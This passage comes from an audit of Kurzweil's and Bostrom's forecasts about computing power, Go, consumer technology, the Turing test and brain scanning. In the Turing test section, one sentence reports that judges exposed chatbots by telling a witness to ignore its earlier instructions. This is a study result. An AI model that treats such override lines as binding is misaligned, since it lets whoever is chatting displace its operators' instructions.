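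The gap is large, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each quarter's new AI capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate the yearly additions would reach 10²⁶ around 2034, only slightly late. But if price-performance keeps doubling every 1.7 years, the chips alone would cost about $16 trillion a year, sixteen times what Kurzweil assumed and about an eighth of world output in 2026. The claim is *not yet due*, and it will probably fail unless chip prices fall much faster.

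### Why these forecasts did better

A forecast of how much computing $1,000 will buy depends only on price-performance. The speed of the largest machine can also rise because someone spends more on chips, connections and electricity. Between 2005 and 2011, the period used to judge Kurzweil's claim, the speed of the fastest supercomputer rose 37-fold, from 2.8 × 10¹⁴ to 1.05 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS. Its power use rose about ninefold, from roughly 1.4 to 12.7 megawatts. Speed per watt rose only fourfold, so most of the gain came from building a bigger machine.

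Using many processors at once also got around the limit on clock speed that made Kurzweil's price forecast wrong. Bostrom expected this in 1997, when he thought silicon technology as it then stood would reach its physical limit around 2007 and suggested making "a great number of moderately fast processors" and connecting them. ASCI Red, the leading machine of 1997, had about 9,000 processors running at 200 megahertz. LineShine has 13.8 million cores running at 1,550 megahertz, less than half the clock speed of the fastest PC chips of 2005.

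Spending mattered less for Bostrom's dates than for the recent growth of AI data centres. In 1997 the US government was paying $94 million for a supercomputer about twice as fast as the record-holder. It later ordered Summit and a sister machine for a combined $325 million. Even if the whole sum had gone to Summit, the bigger budget would explain fewer than two of the sixteen doublings in speed since 1997. Bostrom's prediction succeeded mainly because his slower rate was close to the actual one and his range was wide.

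AI companies have relied much more on spending. Human Progress quotes Epoch AI's study of more than 500 AI supercomputers built between 2019 and 2025, in which the speed of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold each year while the cost of their hardware doubled. Speed per dollar therefore rose only 1.25-fold a year, and about three quarters of the growth in speed came from larger budgets. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds a similar split at the newest sites, where the record for power capacity doubles every ten months and the record for computing speed every seven, so about 70 percent of the growth in speed comes from drawing more power.

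The shift in spending toward companies helps explain why the TOP500 has slowed. According to Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, companies' share of AI computing capacity rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Government and university clusters grew 1.8-fold a year, while private ones grew 2.7-fold.

Bostrom didn't foresee this. He wrote in 1997 that even massive extra funding would bring only "a very modest increase in computing power in the short term". At the average price of AI chips at the end of 2025, the chips in Prometheus would cost about $8.6 billion, some 90 times the price of the 1997 government machine. He also noted that funding for chip development would level out sooner or later. Budgets that double every year must do the same, so the recent trend in the largest machines is a poor guide to the 2030s, even though it has been a better guide than the trend in prices so far.

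### Could digital minds make hardware dearer?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes that as digital minds take up more of the world's computers, hardware might become more expensive because "investors bid up the price for existing computing infrastructure" to match the returns they expect. Eden quotes this passage in *Book Review* and says it has come true.

Some recent evidence is consistent with buyers competing for scarce chips. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech* attributes hardware shortages and soaring prices to AI data centres, and says memory makers have moved almost all their best chips away from consumer products. Nvidia made a net profit of $65.3 billion on quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, so its customers were paying far more than the chips cost to make. Price-performance also hardly improved between 2023 and mid-2024, though a long wait for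 the next chip design would have had the same effect.

Even so, the claim that prices "may" rise is *not scorable*. It is hedged and undated, and its condition is hard to test because people disagree about whether today's AI systems are digital minds. Eden says they are not true AI, so on his view the condition hasn't been met. Bostrom's mechanism also works without digital minds, since investors will bid up the price of computers whenever they expect a high return from running them. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year because they expect such a return.

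## Scoring milestones in games, speech, translation and displays

Machines beat the best Go players about seven years sooner than Bostrom's forecast implied. Most of what Kurzweil described for 2010 came late or has still not caught on.

### The Go forecast

Go is a board game in which two players compete to surround territory with stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Amateurs are ranked up to about 7 dan, and professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. In a table of game-playing programs, Bostrom puts the Zen series at 6 dan in fast games as of 2012 and says programs had been gaining about one dan a year. If that rate continued, he writes, they "might beat the human world champion in about a decade". Counting from the book's publication in July 2014, the deadline is the end of 2024.

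Go programs did improve steadily on average. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* charts Zen's rating on an online Go server from 2009 and finds that it rose by close to one dan a year. An older record comes from the Ing challenges, in which the year's best program played strong teenagers and received extra stones at the start as a handicap. The programs gained a little under one stone a year until 2000, but unevenly. In one year the handicap they needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen, and over another three years it did not fall at all.

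AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of many world titles, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Go has no single world champion, so either of the last two matches could count as a win over the world champion.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers 2017 as the date for the Go milestone. A three-game match proves little about which player is stronger, but in October 2017 DeepMind announced a version of AlphaGo that won 89 of 100 games against the version Ke Jie had played in May. The October version was better than any human unless Ke Jie would have won nearly nine games in ten against the May version. The timing ratio is 0.28 with the 2017 date and 0.16 with the 2016 date, and both count as *early*.

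### Why the programs improved so fast

A Go player has about 250 moves to choose from at each turn, far too many for a program to follow every line of play. Zen used Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many simulated games from the current position and gives more of them to the moves that have been winning. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, added two neural networks. A policy network proposes good moves, and a value network estimates who is winning. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) divides the training into three stages:

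1. The policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players, from 30 million positions.
2. It then played against itself and shifted towards the moves that won.
3. The value network learned from those games to predict the winner.

*Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (2025) lists AlphaGo's win rate as 99.8 percent against other programs, and 86 percent against Zen, the program behind Bostrom's trend, in games that gave Zen a four-stone handicap. One amateur dan is worth roughly one stone, so AlphaGo was more than four dan stronger than Zen, which had gained only about one dan since 2012.

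Part of the jump came from money. Grace's 2013 study lists the makers of the leading Go programs, and nearly all were individuals, pairs or university groups. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20 people, and its largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Its rating ranged from about 2,200 points, an amateur's level, to more than 3,000, depending only on the hardware. Grace found that Go programs gained around 100 points each time their computing power doubled, and less as they got stronger. At 100 points per doubling, a gain of 800 points takes eight doublings. With GPU performance per dollar doubling every 2.46 years, a Go programmer would have had to wait about twenty years for the hardware to become cheap enough.

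Money also went into training. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the computation used to train the largest AI systems grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network of 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of October 2017. No one could have predicted this growth of roughly tenfold a year from a hobbyist's rating history.

Better methods mattered too. AlphaGo Zero learned only from games against itself and, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), passed the original AlphaGo after 36 hours of training. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's in five months with seven GPUs, without using search during training. Their result suggests that much of DeepMind's hardware made up for methods nobody had yet worked out. But they had newer chips and a decade of other people's results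 to build on, so it doesn't show that a small team could have done the same in 2015.

### Is a forecast that was too slow a success?

Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that AlphaGo's win came "a decade before many experts thought possible". He runs DeepMind, so he has a reason to stress the surprise, but some experts did expect a longer wait. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, had expected it to take about ten more years. Nobody had surveyed the field, however, and some forecasts were shorter. The poker researcher Michael Bowling, asked about a year before the Fan Hui match became public, said five years at most. Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, extended the trend in computer Go in 2011 and got a date of 2015.

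Yamashita and Bostrom used much the same trend, and their predictions may differ because of the scale. Bostrom doesn't show his working, but one amateur grade and nine professional grades lie above 6 dan, and ten grades at one a year would take a decade. Professional grades, however, are much closer together than amateur ones. They are usually estimated to be about a third of a stone apart, so a top professional is only four or five stones above an amateur 6 dan. At one stone a year from 2012, programs would reach that level in 2016 or 2017, which is when AlphaGo did. The programs had barely improved for three years and then improved sharply, as they had in the Ing challenges.

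Read strictly, the condition "if this rate of improvement continues" was not met, because progress first slowed and then sped up sharply. The audit's rules would then make the claim not scorable. The audit instead treats the condition as requiring at least that rate, because it was meant to warn that progress might stall. Over the whole period the programs gained at least a dan a year, so the condition was met.

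The verdict is *early*. Bostrom was right that programs would win and that the existing rate of progress was enough, but he was wrong about the date by more than seven years, which matters in a book about how much time people have to prepare. He wrote only that programs "might" win, so if none had won by 2024, he could have said that he never promised it. The audit would still have marked the claim missed, because he gave both a rate and a date.

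### Poker

In his entry on poker, Bostrom writes that programs "remain slightly below the best humans" at full-ring Texas hold 'em, which usually seats nine players, but are superhuman in some variants. The entry describes the present and makes no prediction, so it is *not scorable*. It went out of date quickly. In January 2015 Bowling's group announced that it had essentially solved the two-player game with fixed bet sizes. In 2017 Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of the two-player game with unlimited bets. In 2019 Pluribus, from Carnegie Mellon and Facebook, beat professionals at tables of six. No program has played a comparable match at a full ring, but Pluribus had already handled the main difficulty of facing several opponents whose cards are hidden.

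### Kurzweil's page of predictions for 2010

Of the ten predictions for 2010 in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil graded seven correct, two essentially correct and one partially correct. The audit applies the same test it used for eyeglass displays: whether at least one American adult in ten used the technology by 31 December 2010. Dates for technologies that reached that level later are approximate, because nobody surveyed most of these uses every year.

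| Prediction for 2010 | His grade | State in 2010 | What followed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers woven into clothing | Correct | A few novelty garments | Watches and rings are common, smart clothes rare | Missed |
| Fast wireless internet at all times | Correct | About a quarter of American adults had smartphones | About nine in ten do | On time |
| A worldwide mesh of linked devices | Correct | Company data centres | Bigger company data centres | Missed |
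| Displays in eyeglasses and contact lenses | Essentially correct | Military and specialist use | Still uncommon | Missed |
| Tiny devices that project sound environments | Correct | Specialist loudspeakers | Earphones with surround sound, from about 2020 | Late, by about 10 years |
| Full-immersion virtual reality at any time | Essentially correct | No consumer headset worth the name | Millions of headsets, little regular use | Missed |
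| Displays that overlay the real world | Correct | A few new phone apps | Common on phones from about 2016 | Late, by about 5 years |
| Live translation | Correct | Apps for a few pairs of languages | Routine by 2019 | Late, by about 8 years |
| Online information in daily activities | Correct | Smartphone apps | Nearly universal | On time |
| Virtual assistants | Partially correct | Experimental | Common on phones from about 2012 | Late, by about 2 years |

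Kurzweil's grades differ from these verdicts mostly because of what he accepted as evidence. For clothing, he counted phones and music players in pockets. But on page 105 of the same book he had written that computers would "disappear as distinct physical objects", which phones haven't done. IEEE Spectrum points out that the BlackBerry smartphone and the Palm-based Treo were on sale by 2002, so on his loose reading the forecast had come true before he made it. His better evidence is a market estimate that about 25 million processors went into clothing in 2009. Clothes makers sell tens of billions of garments a year, so fewer than one in a thousand had a processor.

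Kurzweil graded his virtual reality prediction "essentially correct" because the games industry was moving that way. He cited 3D television and Microsoft's Kinect, a camera that let people control games by moving their bodies. Neither fits what he had described. In *Accelerated Living*, he said that virtual reality in 2010 would "look and sound like being together" in person, and in 2003 he expected it to come from contact lenses. Microsoft stopped making the Kinect in 2017, at about the time television makers gave up on 3D. The first good consumer headsets went on sale in 2016, but the people who buy them don't use them much. In a 2023 survey by the investment bank Piper Sandler, 29 percent of American teenagers owned a headset, and only 4 percent of those owners used it every day.

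The verdict on the "worldwide mesh" is the one in the table most open to dispute. Kurzweil says the mesh is what people now call the cloud, but he defined it as a web in which every linked device acts as a server, so that ordinary machines together form vast supercomputers. The cloud is nearly the opposite, because a few companies own the computers and everyone else rents time on them. The prediction would count as on time if judged only by whether people in 2010 could use remote computing power. The distinction matters because Kurzweil used the same idea of borrowing idle machines to bring forward his date for brain-level computing.

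His prediction about wireless access holds up better. Most connections in 2010 were slow by later standards, but they were much faster than the 200 kilobits a second that American regulators counted as broadband in 2005. The same phones fulfilled his prediction about online information, so the tally groups the two successes together.

Kurzweil's book illustrates its prediction of displays that overlay the real world with a retinal display that reminds its wearer who Dr. John Smith is. If the prediction required that kind of display, it would fail along with the one about eyeglass displays, and the audit would penalize Kurzweil twice for one error. The audit therefore accepts overlays on any screen. Kurzweil wrote in 2010 that overlay apps had only just become popular on phones, and widespread use took several more years.

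The translation claim was for "essentially subtitles on the world". Word Lens, an app that Kurzweil cites, came close at the end of 2010. It replaced the words on a sign with a translation on the phone's screen, but only between English and Spanish. In 2014 Bostrom still called machine translation imperfect, though good enough for many purposes. Systems at the time built statistical models from texts paired with their translations. Google began moving to neural networks in 2016, and quality rose sharply. By 2025 Google reported that its services were translating about a trillion words a month.

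Kurzweil says that in the autumn of 2009 many observers thought dictating to a phone was a distant prospect, but that about a month later a dictation app was the most popular free iPhone app. Bostrom drafted fragments of *Superintelligence* by dictation.

The predicted software and networks arrived, on time or late, but most of the predicted wearable devices did not. A phone owner can install a translator in a minute and get improvements for free. Display glasses have to be light, cheap and good-looking, stay cool, and run all day on a tiny battery before anyone will wear them. Kurzweil was often right about what people would want a computer to do but wrong about the device they would use. He expected computers to disappear into glasses, clothes and furniture, but the smartphone took over most of the tasks on his list. Earphones are the exception among wearable devices, and people were already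 used to wearing them.

For the milestones that arrived later than Kurzweil predicted, the timing ratios range from about 1.4 for assistants to about 2.8 for sound, and the delays range from two to ten years. Neither a fixed delay nor a rule that everything takes twice as long fits them well.

### What people do without thinking

Bostrom quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who was struck that AI had managed nearly everything that requires thinking but had failed at most of what people and animals do "without thinking". The remark gives no date, so it is *not scorable*, but it has since held up for some tasks and not for others.

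The first half of Knuth's remark was too generous. Programs of 2014 could beat a chess champion and check a chip design, but they could not solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Hassabis, a DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard there, and a version of Google's Gemini model reached gold in 2025. AI became able to do much of the "thinking" only after Knuth's remark, in the same years as several of the things he called harder.

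Seeing was one of the abilities Knuth had in mind. By 2015 neural networks made fewer mistakes than a trained person on ImageNet, the standard test of recognising objects in photographs. When Bostrom wrote, European and Australian border posts already used face recognition, and the US State Department ran a system with more than 75 million photographs. Narrow tests like ImageNet are easier than making sense of a busy street, so these results cover only part of what Knuth meant.

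Robots' ability to move about in the world has lagged further behind. Bostrom put the number of industrial robots at over a million, and the International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million in 2024. Most of them repeat set movements in factories. Companies have begun to sell humanoid robots for the home, but few households own a robot that does more than clean floors or mow the lawn.

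Self-driving cars have got further. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened driverless taxi rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. By early 2026 it was giving more than 400,000 paid driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, still fewer than one in ten thousand of the trips Americans make. In 2010 Kurzweil estimated that his self-driving forecast was about ten years off, which was a good guess for the cars.

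*The Singularity Is Near* also describes some military plans. A Pentagon group called Project Alpha envisioned a fighting force in 2025 that "is largely robotic". The army expected to field the Future Combat System, a network of robots and vehicles, in the 2010s, but cancelled it in 2009. Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine, but people steer most of them and soldiers still hold the ground. Kurzweil was reporting other people's plans, so the audit does not count them. The claim about 2025 would be *missed* if he had made it himself.

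One explanation, which the roboticist Hans Moravec offered in the 1980s, is that perception and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years and abstract reasoning much more recently, so the skills that feel effortless are the most refined. A second possible explanation is that some tasks are much easier to simulate. AlphaGo Zero could learn entirely by playing against itself because the rules of Go let a computer simulate the game exactly, millions of times. Nobody has an equally accurate simulation of a kitchen, with its wet plates and half-open drawers, so a robot has to learn partly from real attempts, which can't be sped up in the same way and sometimes cause damage.

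## Scoring predictions about language and the Turing test

Language models passed short Turing tests in 2025, more than four years before the deadline in *The Singularity Is Near*. But Kurzweil also bet money on the outcome, under rules that require much longer interviews, and nobody appears to have run that test yet. Bostrom's main claim about language has no date. He thought a machine that understood language as well as an adult could do everything else people can do, or would be close to it.

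### The bet with Kapor

In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) wagered $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation runs the bet. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argues that to pass the Turing test, a computer would have to converse at least as well as a person on any subject a judge might raise. He says that people draw on their bodies, their emotions and a lifetime of contact with the world when they talk. He could conceive of a machine with a perfect exam score, because exams mostly reward stored facts, but not one with a human imagination. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil replied that engineers would learn to write such programs by reverse engineering the brain, and that this research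 was accelerating.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the procedure:

1. A committee of three chooses three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges don't know. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one committee seat, and those two members choose the third.
2. Each judge interviews the computer and the three foils by text message, for two hours each. One trial therefore takes 24 hours of interviews. All the candidates may invent life stories.
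3. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human, then ranks the four from least to most human.
4. The computer passes if at least two judges take it for a human and its median rank equals or beats that of at least two foils.

Because of the ranking, even a computer that imitated people perfectly could fail the test. If the judges ranked the candidates at random, and each named the lowest-ranked candidate as the machine, the computer would pass a trial with probability 9/16, or 56 percent. A session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. In a three-trial session, its chance of success would be 92 percent if it had to pass one trial, 59 percent if it had to pass two, and 18 percent if it had to pass all three. The committee will have to settle this before the final session in 2029.

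Any committee member can call an earlier session by paying for it, but nobody has reported one, so the bet is still open. Matthew_Barnett (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether Kurzweil would win, in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*. In October 2025, forecasters there put his chance at 85 percent.

Kurzweil has already rejected one claimed pass. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of its judges in five-minute chats. Its promoters announced that it had passed the Turing test, citing Turing's remark that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of spotting the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this remark was a separate prediction, not the criterion for the test. Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how poor the chatbot was and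 said he expected a long period of dubious claims.

### The controlled tests

The first convincing pass came in March 2025. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which one was human. Judges who can't tell the difference should choose the machine half the time. The judges in the study chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of its games, so they found it more convincing than the real people. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) added a fifteen-minute version.

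| Test | Length | Participants | Machine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | 5 minutes | 284, over 1,023 games | GPT-4.5 | Chosen as the human in 73% of games |
| | | | Llama 3.1 | 56% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2026 | 15 minutes | 205, over 396 games | GPT-5 | 59% |
| | | | Llama 3.1 | 56% |
| Finnish test, 2026 | 30 to 100 minutes | 36 | ChatGPT 5.2 | 47% of judges right, 44% wrong |

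In the five-minute games, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online workers took turns as judge and witness. The experimenters included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that participants were paying attention. It won 23 percent of its games.

GPT-4.5 and Llama won only when their prompt told them to play a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. When the prompt told them only to convince the judge that they were human, their win rates fell to 36 and 38 percent. A critic could call the persona a trick, but Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind. They add that in a side-by-side test the machine has to seem more human than a real person, which takes more than avoiding obvious mistakes.

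The judges mostly made small talk. Only 12 percent of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had in mind. Judges did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its earlier instructions, but few tried it. They were often right when they picked the witness who didn't know something as the human. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness rather than intelligence.

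The longest test comes from Finland. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because it had seen much less Finnish than English in training and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. They gave it the same game description that the human players got and had it write its own role instructions. The judges did no better than chance. They took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human, and when they judged by language they were wrong more often than right.

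Machines do worse in other formats. *Human or Machine?* (2026) tested spoken conversation. Listeners judged the best system to be human 37.8 percent of the time in English, and judged real speakers to be human 86.7 percent of the time. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants compared group discussions written by people with ones written by models, and mistook the models' discussions for the human ones in 39 percent of cases. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) ran 72,191 short tests with 1,916 human judges on tasks such as captioning images and estimating colours, and found machines getting closer to people in both language and vision.

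### Five minutes against two hours

A judge in the bet interviews each candidate for two hours, 24 times as long as an entire five-minute game. A typical conversation in the fifteen-minute games had 22 messages, so a two-hour interview at the same pace would have about 180.

It isn't clear how much the extra time would help. The best comparison is Llama 3.1, which played both lengths with the same persona against online workers. It won 65 percent of the five-minute games and 56 percent of the fifteen-minute ones. The drop suggests that longer conversations help judges, but a difference that size could easily be chance. GPT-5's 59 percent is also below GPT-4.5's score, but comparing different models shows little about the effect of time.

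The Finnish games lasted much longer, but each judge asked only about five questions because they were also answering someone else's questions and writing down their reasons. Of the 33 judges who reached a definite verdict, 17 were right. With so few judges, their true accuracy could be as high as two in three, which would be a clear failure for the machine.

The bet's judges may also be better at telling machines from people, because the committee can choose people who study chatbots for a living. Nobody has yet tested a group like that. Jones and Bergen think that tests of an hour or more, expert judges and prizes for correct answers might all make the test harder. But the machines in these experiments were general-purpose chatbots with a page of instructions, and someone trying to win Kurzweil's bet could train a system for the purpose and practise against experts. The bet also allows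 only text, so the judges can't test the candidates with pictures, where today's models make most of their mistakes.

| Criterion | Evidence | Verdict on Kurzweil's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's remark: judges right no more than 70% of the time after 5 minutes | Judges right in 27% of games against GPT-4.5 | On time |
| Judges no better than chance, 5 minutes | GPT-4.5 and Llama 3.1, March 2025 | On time |
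| Judges no better than chance, 15 minutes | GPT-5 and Llama 3.1, published May 2026 | On time |
| Judges no better than chance, about an hour | 36 Finnish games, May 2026 | On time, on thin evidence |
| The bet's rules | No session held | Not yet due |

The audit uses the bet's rules, so the verdict is *not yet due*. Kurzweil agreed to those rules three years before the book came out, so they are the best evidence of what he meant by passing. They also fit his statement that a pass would show intelligence indistinguishable from a human's, which nobody can establish in five minutes. Using them works against him for now, because the five-minute standard would give a timing ratio of about 0.8, comfortably on time. He will probably win the bet if somebody holds a session with a system built for it, although the ranking rule makes the result depend a good deal on luck.

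### Why language was thought to be AI-complete

Bostrom's claim rests on an idea common among researchers when he wrote, that some problems are "AI-complete". Solving one of these would be about as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. The term is modelled on "NP-complete" in computing, where a fast method for solving any NP-complete problem would give a fast method for a whole class of others.

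A classic argument for putting language in this category comes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In the sentence "The council refused the protesters a permit because they feared violence", a reader knows at once that "they" means the council. If the sentence ends "because they advocated violence", "they" means the protesters. The grammar is the same in both, so the reader must be using knowledge of what councils and protesters are likely to want. Understanding other sentences can require knowing that water spills, that people lie or that a proof has a gap. Since people can write about anything, a machine that understood everything they wrote would need to know nearly everything they know and be able to reason about it.

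Bostrom concludes that whoever built an AI that understood language as well as an adult would "in all likelihood" have built one that could do everything else, or be "a very short step" from it. Three pages earlier he describes how a similar argument failed for chess. People had assumed that a grandmaster-level program would need abstract concepts, flexible plans and perhaps a model of its opponent's thinking, but a special-purpose algorithm turned out to be enough. He doesn't explain why language should be different, but a reasonable answer is that a chess program only has to deal with chess, while a conversation can turn to any subject.

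### Did everything else follow?

The main evidence against Bostrom is that fluent language came years before general competence. If language had been as hard as everything else together, a system that mastered it should have been able to do the rest too. By about 2019, language models correctly interpreted about nine in ten sentences of Winograd's kind, yet few people thought those models were close to general intelligence. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT could write essays and hold conversations, but it made elementary mistakes in arithmetic and couldn't carry out a project lasting several days.

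A defender would say that Bostrom's condition had not been met, because those models wrote well but often misread text, and so didn't understand language as well as an adult. This objection is reasonable, since fluency is easier to produce than understanding. But if a model's failure at some other task always counts as proof that it doesn't really understand language, then the claim is true by definition.

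The later achievements of the same line of models count in his favour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists a gold-medal performance in 2025 at the ICPC World Finals, the leading programming contest for university students. For 2026, it lists computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a computer language for checking proofs. Models also write much of the code at the leading AI laboratories and do a growing share of their research. All this came within about four years of ChatGPT. Nothing comparable followed after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, and its successors are still chess programs.

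But fluent models reached these results partly because developers gave them much more training on problems with checkable answers, such as programs that either run or don't, and connected them to tools. Most of what followed is also work that people do in writing, such as code, proofs and research papers, so a system that has learned from a vast amount of text has a head start. An ability that doesn't come in the form of text, such as seeing, is a better test of Bostrom's "everything else".

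### Uneven ability

*Humanity's First Exam*, a benchmark from Google researchers, measures how reliably models answer questions that ordinary people find easy. It has 544 questions in groups of four, with small variations within each group. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter measure, which credits a model for a group of four questions only if it answers all of them correctly on each of four tries. On that measure, the top five averaged 86 percent, and the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92 percent.

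Visual perception errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73 percent of all wrong answers. On the strict measure, the nine best models scored 83 to 97 percent on text-only groups and 64 to 89 percent on groups with images. Longer reasoning helped much more with text than with pictures. When the researchers cut the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks and by 3 points on vision.

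Single human raters got 91 percent of these questions right, fewer than the best models. If their mistakes were independent, a person with that accuracy who answered each question once would get all four in a group right 68 percent of the time, compared with 84 to 91 percent for the top five models. The researchers didn't ask people the same question repeatedly, so nobody knows how a person would score on the strict measure.

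The benchmark includes only questions that at least one of several models from earlier in 2026 had failed, which makes models look worse than they would on a random sample of easy questions. It also includes only groups in which at least three of four people had solved the original question, which makes people look better. Before that filter, people got 80 percent right.

The tasks that people and models find hard are more informative than their total scores. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in the models. Progress in language brought many other abilities with it, but not human sight to the same standard.

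The benchmark also offers evidence on whether models understand language as well as adults do. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and missed the changed detail. An attentive adult can make the same mistake, and three of the four raters did something similar by naming a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. On text alone, the best models now read about as reliably as the people in the study.

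### What a fair criterion would have been

Bostrom's claim is *not scorable* because it has no date, and he doesn't define "a very short step" or explain how to tell when a machine understands as well as an adult. He could have fixed this in 2014 with a three-part criterion.

1. **When the clock starts.** One system matches the median adult on written comprehension questions it has never seen, answers as consistently as adults do, and gets through two-hour text interviews without judges identifying it.
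2. **How long it runs.** Two years. The expert survey in Bostrom's own book uses that as its shorter interval for the step from human-level machines to superintelligence.
3. **What must follow.** The same system, or a successor that its makers haven't redesigned for particular jobs, does at least eight of ten tasks from a list fixed in advance. The list includes seeing, planning over weeks, learning an unfamiliar skill and working with physical objects.

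Two wagers by the AI critic Gary Marcus could serve as models for such a list. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) describe a bet offered to Elon Musk, who didn't respond. It set five tasks for 2029, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. In a later bet, Marcus and his opponent agreed that success at eight of ten tasks would be strong evidence of general intelligence, as long as the tasks weren't done by ten entirely separate systems. A panel of judges would decide the outcome. The condition about separate systems matters most for Bostrom's claim, because without it a company could buy a chess program, a translator and a robot and call the collection general.

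With the two-year limit, the result depends almost entirely on when the clock starts.

| Language counts as mastered when | Date | Two years later | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model converses and writes fluently | November 2022 | Models of late 2024 still failed at many ordinary tasks | Missed |
| Judges can't identify it in five minutes | March 2025 | March 2027 | Not yet due |
| It meets the full condition above | Not yet shown | | Not yet due |

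Fluent writing is too low a standard for Bostrom's prediction, which specified the understanding of an adult. The five-minute test is a little better, but it measures imitation more than comprehension. To meet Bostrom's standard by the March 2027 deadline, models would have to improve quickly at seeing and at physical work.

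## Scoring predictions about the route: brain scanning, emulation, nanotechnology and learning methods

Kurzweil expected engineers to reach human-level AI by scanning the brain, working out its methods and copying them. Bostrom also looked to neuroscience in the 1990s, though by 2014 he considered several routes possible. Brain scans contributed little to the language models that now pass short Turing tests. Companies built these models by training ever larger artificial neural networks with backpropagation, a method from the 1980s that Bostrom once thought would not scale.

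### Kurzweil's argument from brain scanning

Kurzweil accepts that fast hardware is not enough without the right software. AI Impacts reconstructs his reasons for expecting that software by 2029:

1. Scanning tools double their resolution in space and time every year.
2. Databases of brain scans, and of models built from them, also double in size about once a year.
3. Researchers quickly turn new data into working models.
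4. Understanding of the brain therefore grows exponentially, and will be good enough by the end of the 2020s.

He repeated the two doubling rates in 2010, but the one for resolution has not held. A good research scan of a living person's brain in 2005 divided it into cubes one millimetre across. In 2024 French researchers published images from the most powerful scanner yet used on people, with a resolution of 0.2 by 0.2 by 1 millimetre. That is a 25-fold gain in 19 years, while yearly doubling would have given a 500,000-fold gain. Even if the new scanner were also 100 times faster, the combined gain would fall far short. The verdict is *missed*.

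The claim about data did better. The largest sets of electron-microscope images of brain tissue grew from gigabytes in the mid-2000s to more than a petabyte, roughly a million-fold increase, or close to doubling every year. I score it *on time*, though nobody has a complete count of brain data.

The third step is therefore the important one. If models followed closely behind data, they should have improved as fast as the data did. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this in 2011, arguing that each advance in neuroscience uncovers more complexity, so progress slows as understanding deepens. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be manageable because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes. That figure limits the length of the instructions for growing a brain, but it is a poor guide to the difficulty of working out what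 grows, just as the rules of Go fit on a page but don't show how to play well.

Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that within two decades scientists would understand in detail how every region of the brain works. They do not, so the prediction is scored as *missed*.

### Maps and simulations

Neuroscientists map a brain by cutting it into extremely thin slices, photographing each slice with an electron microscope and tracing every nerve fibre through the stack. A simulation also needs rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

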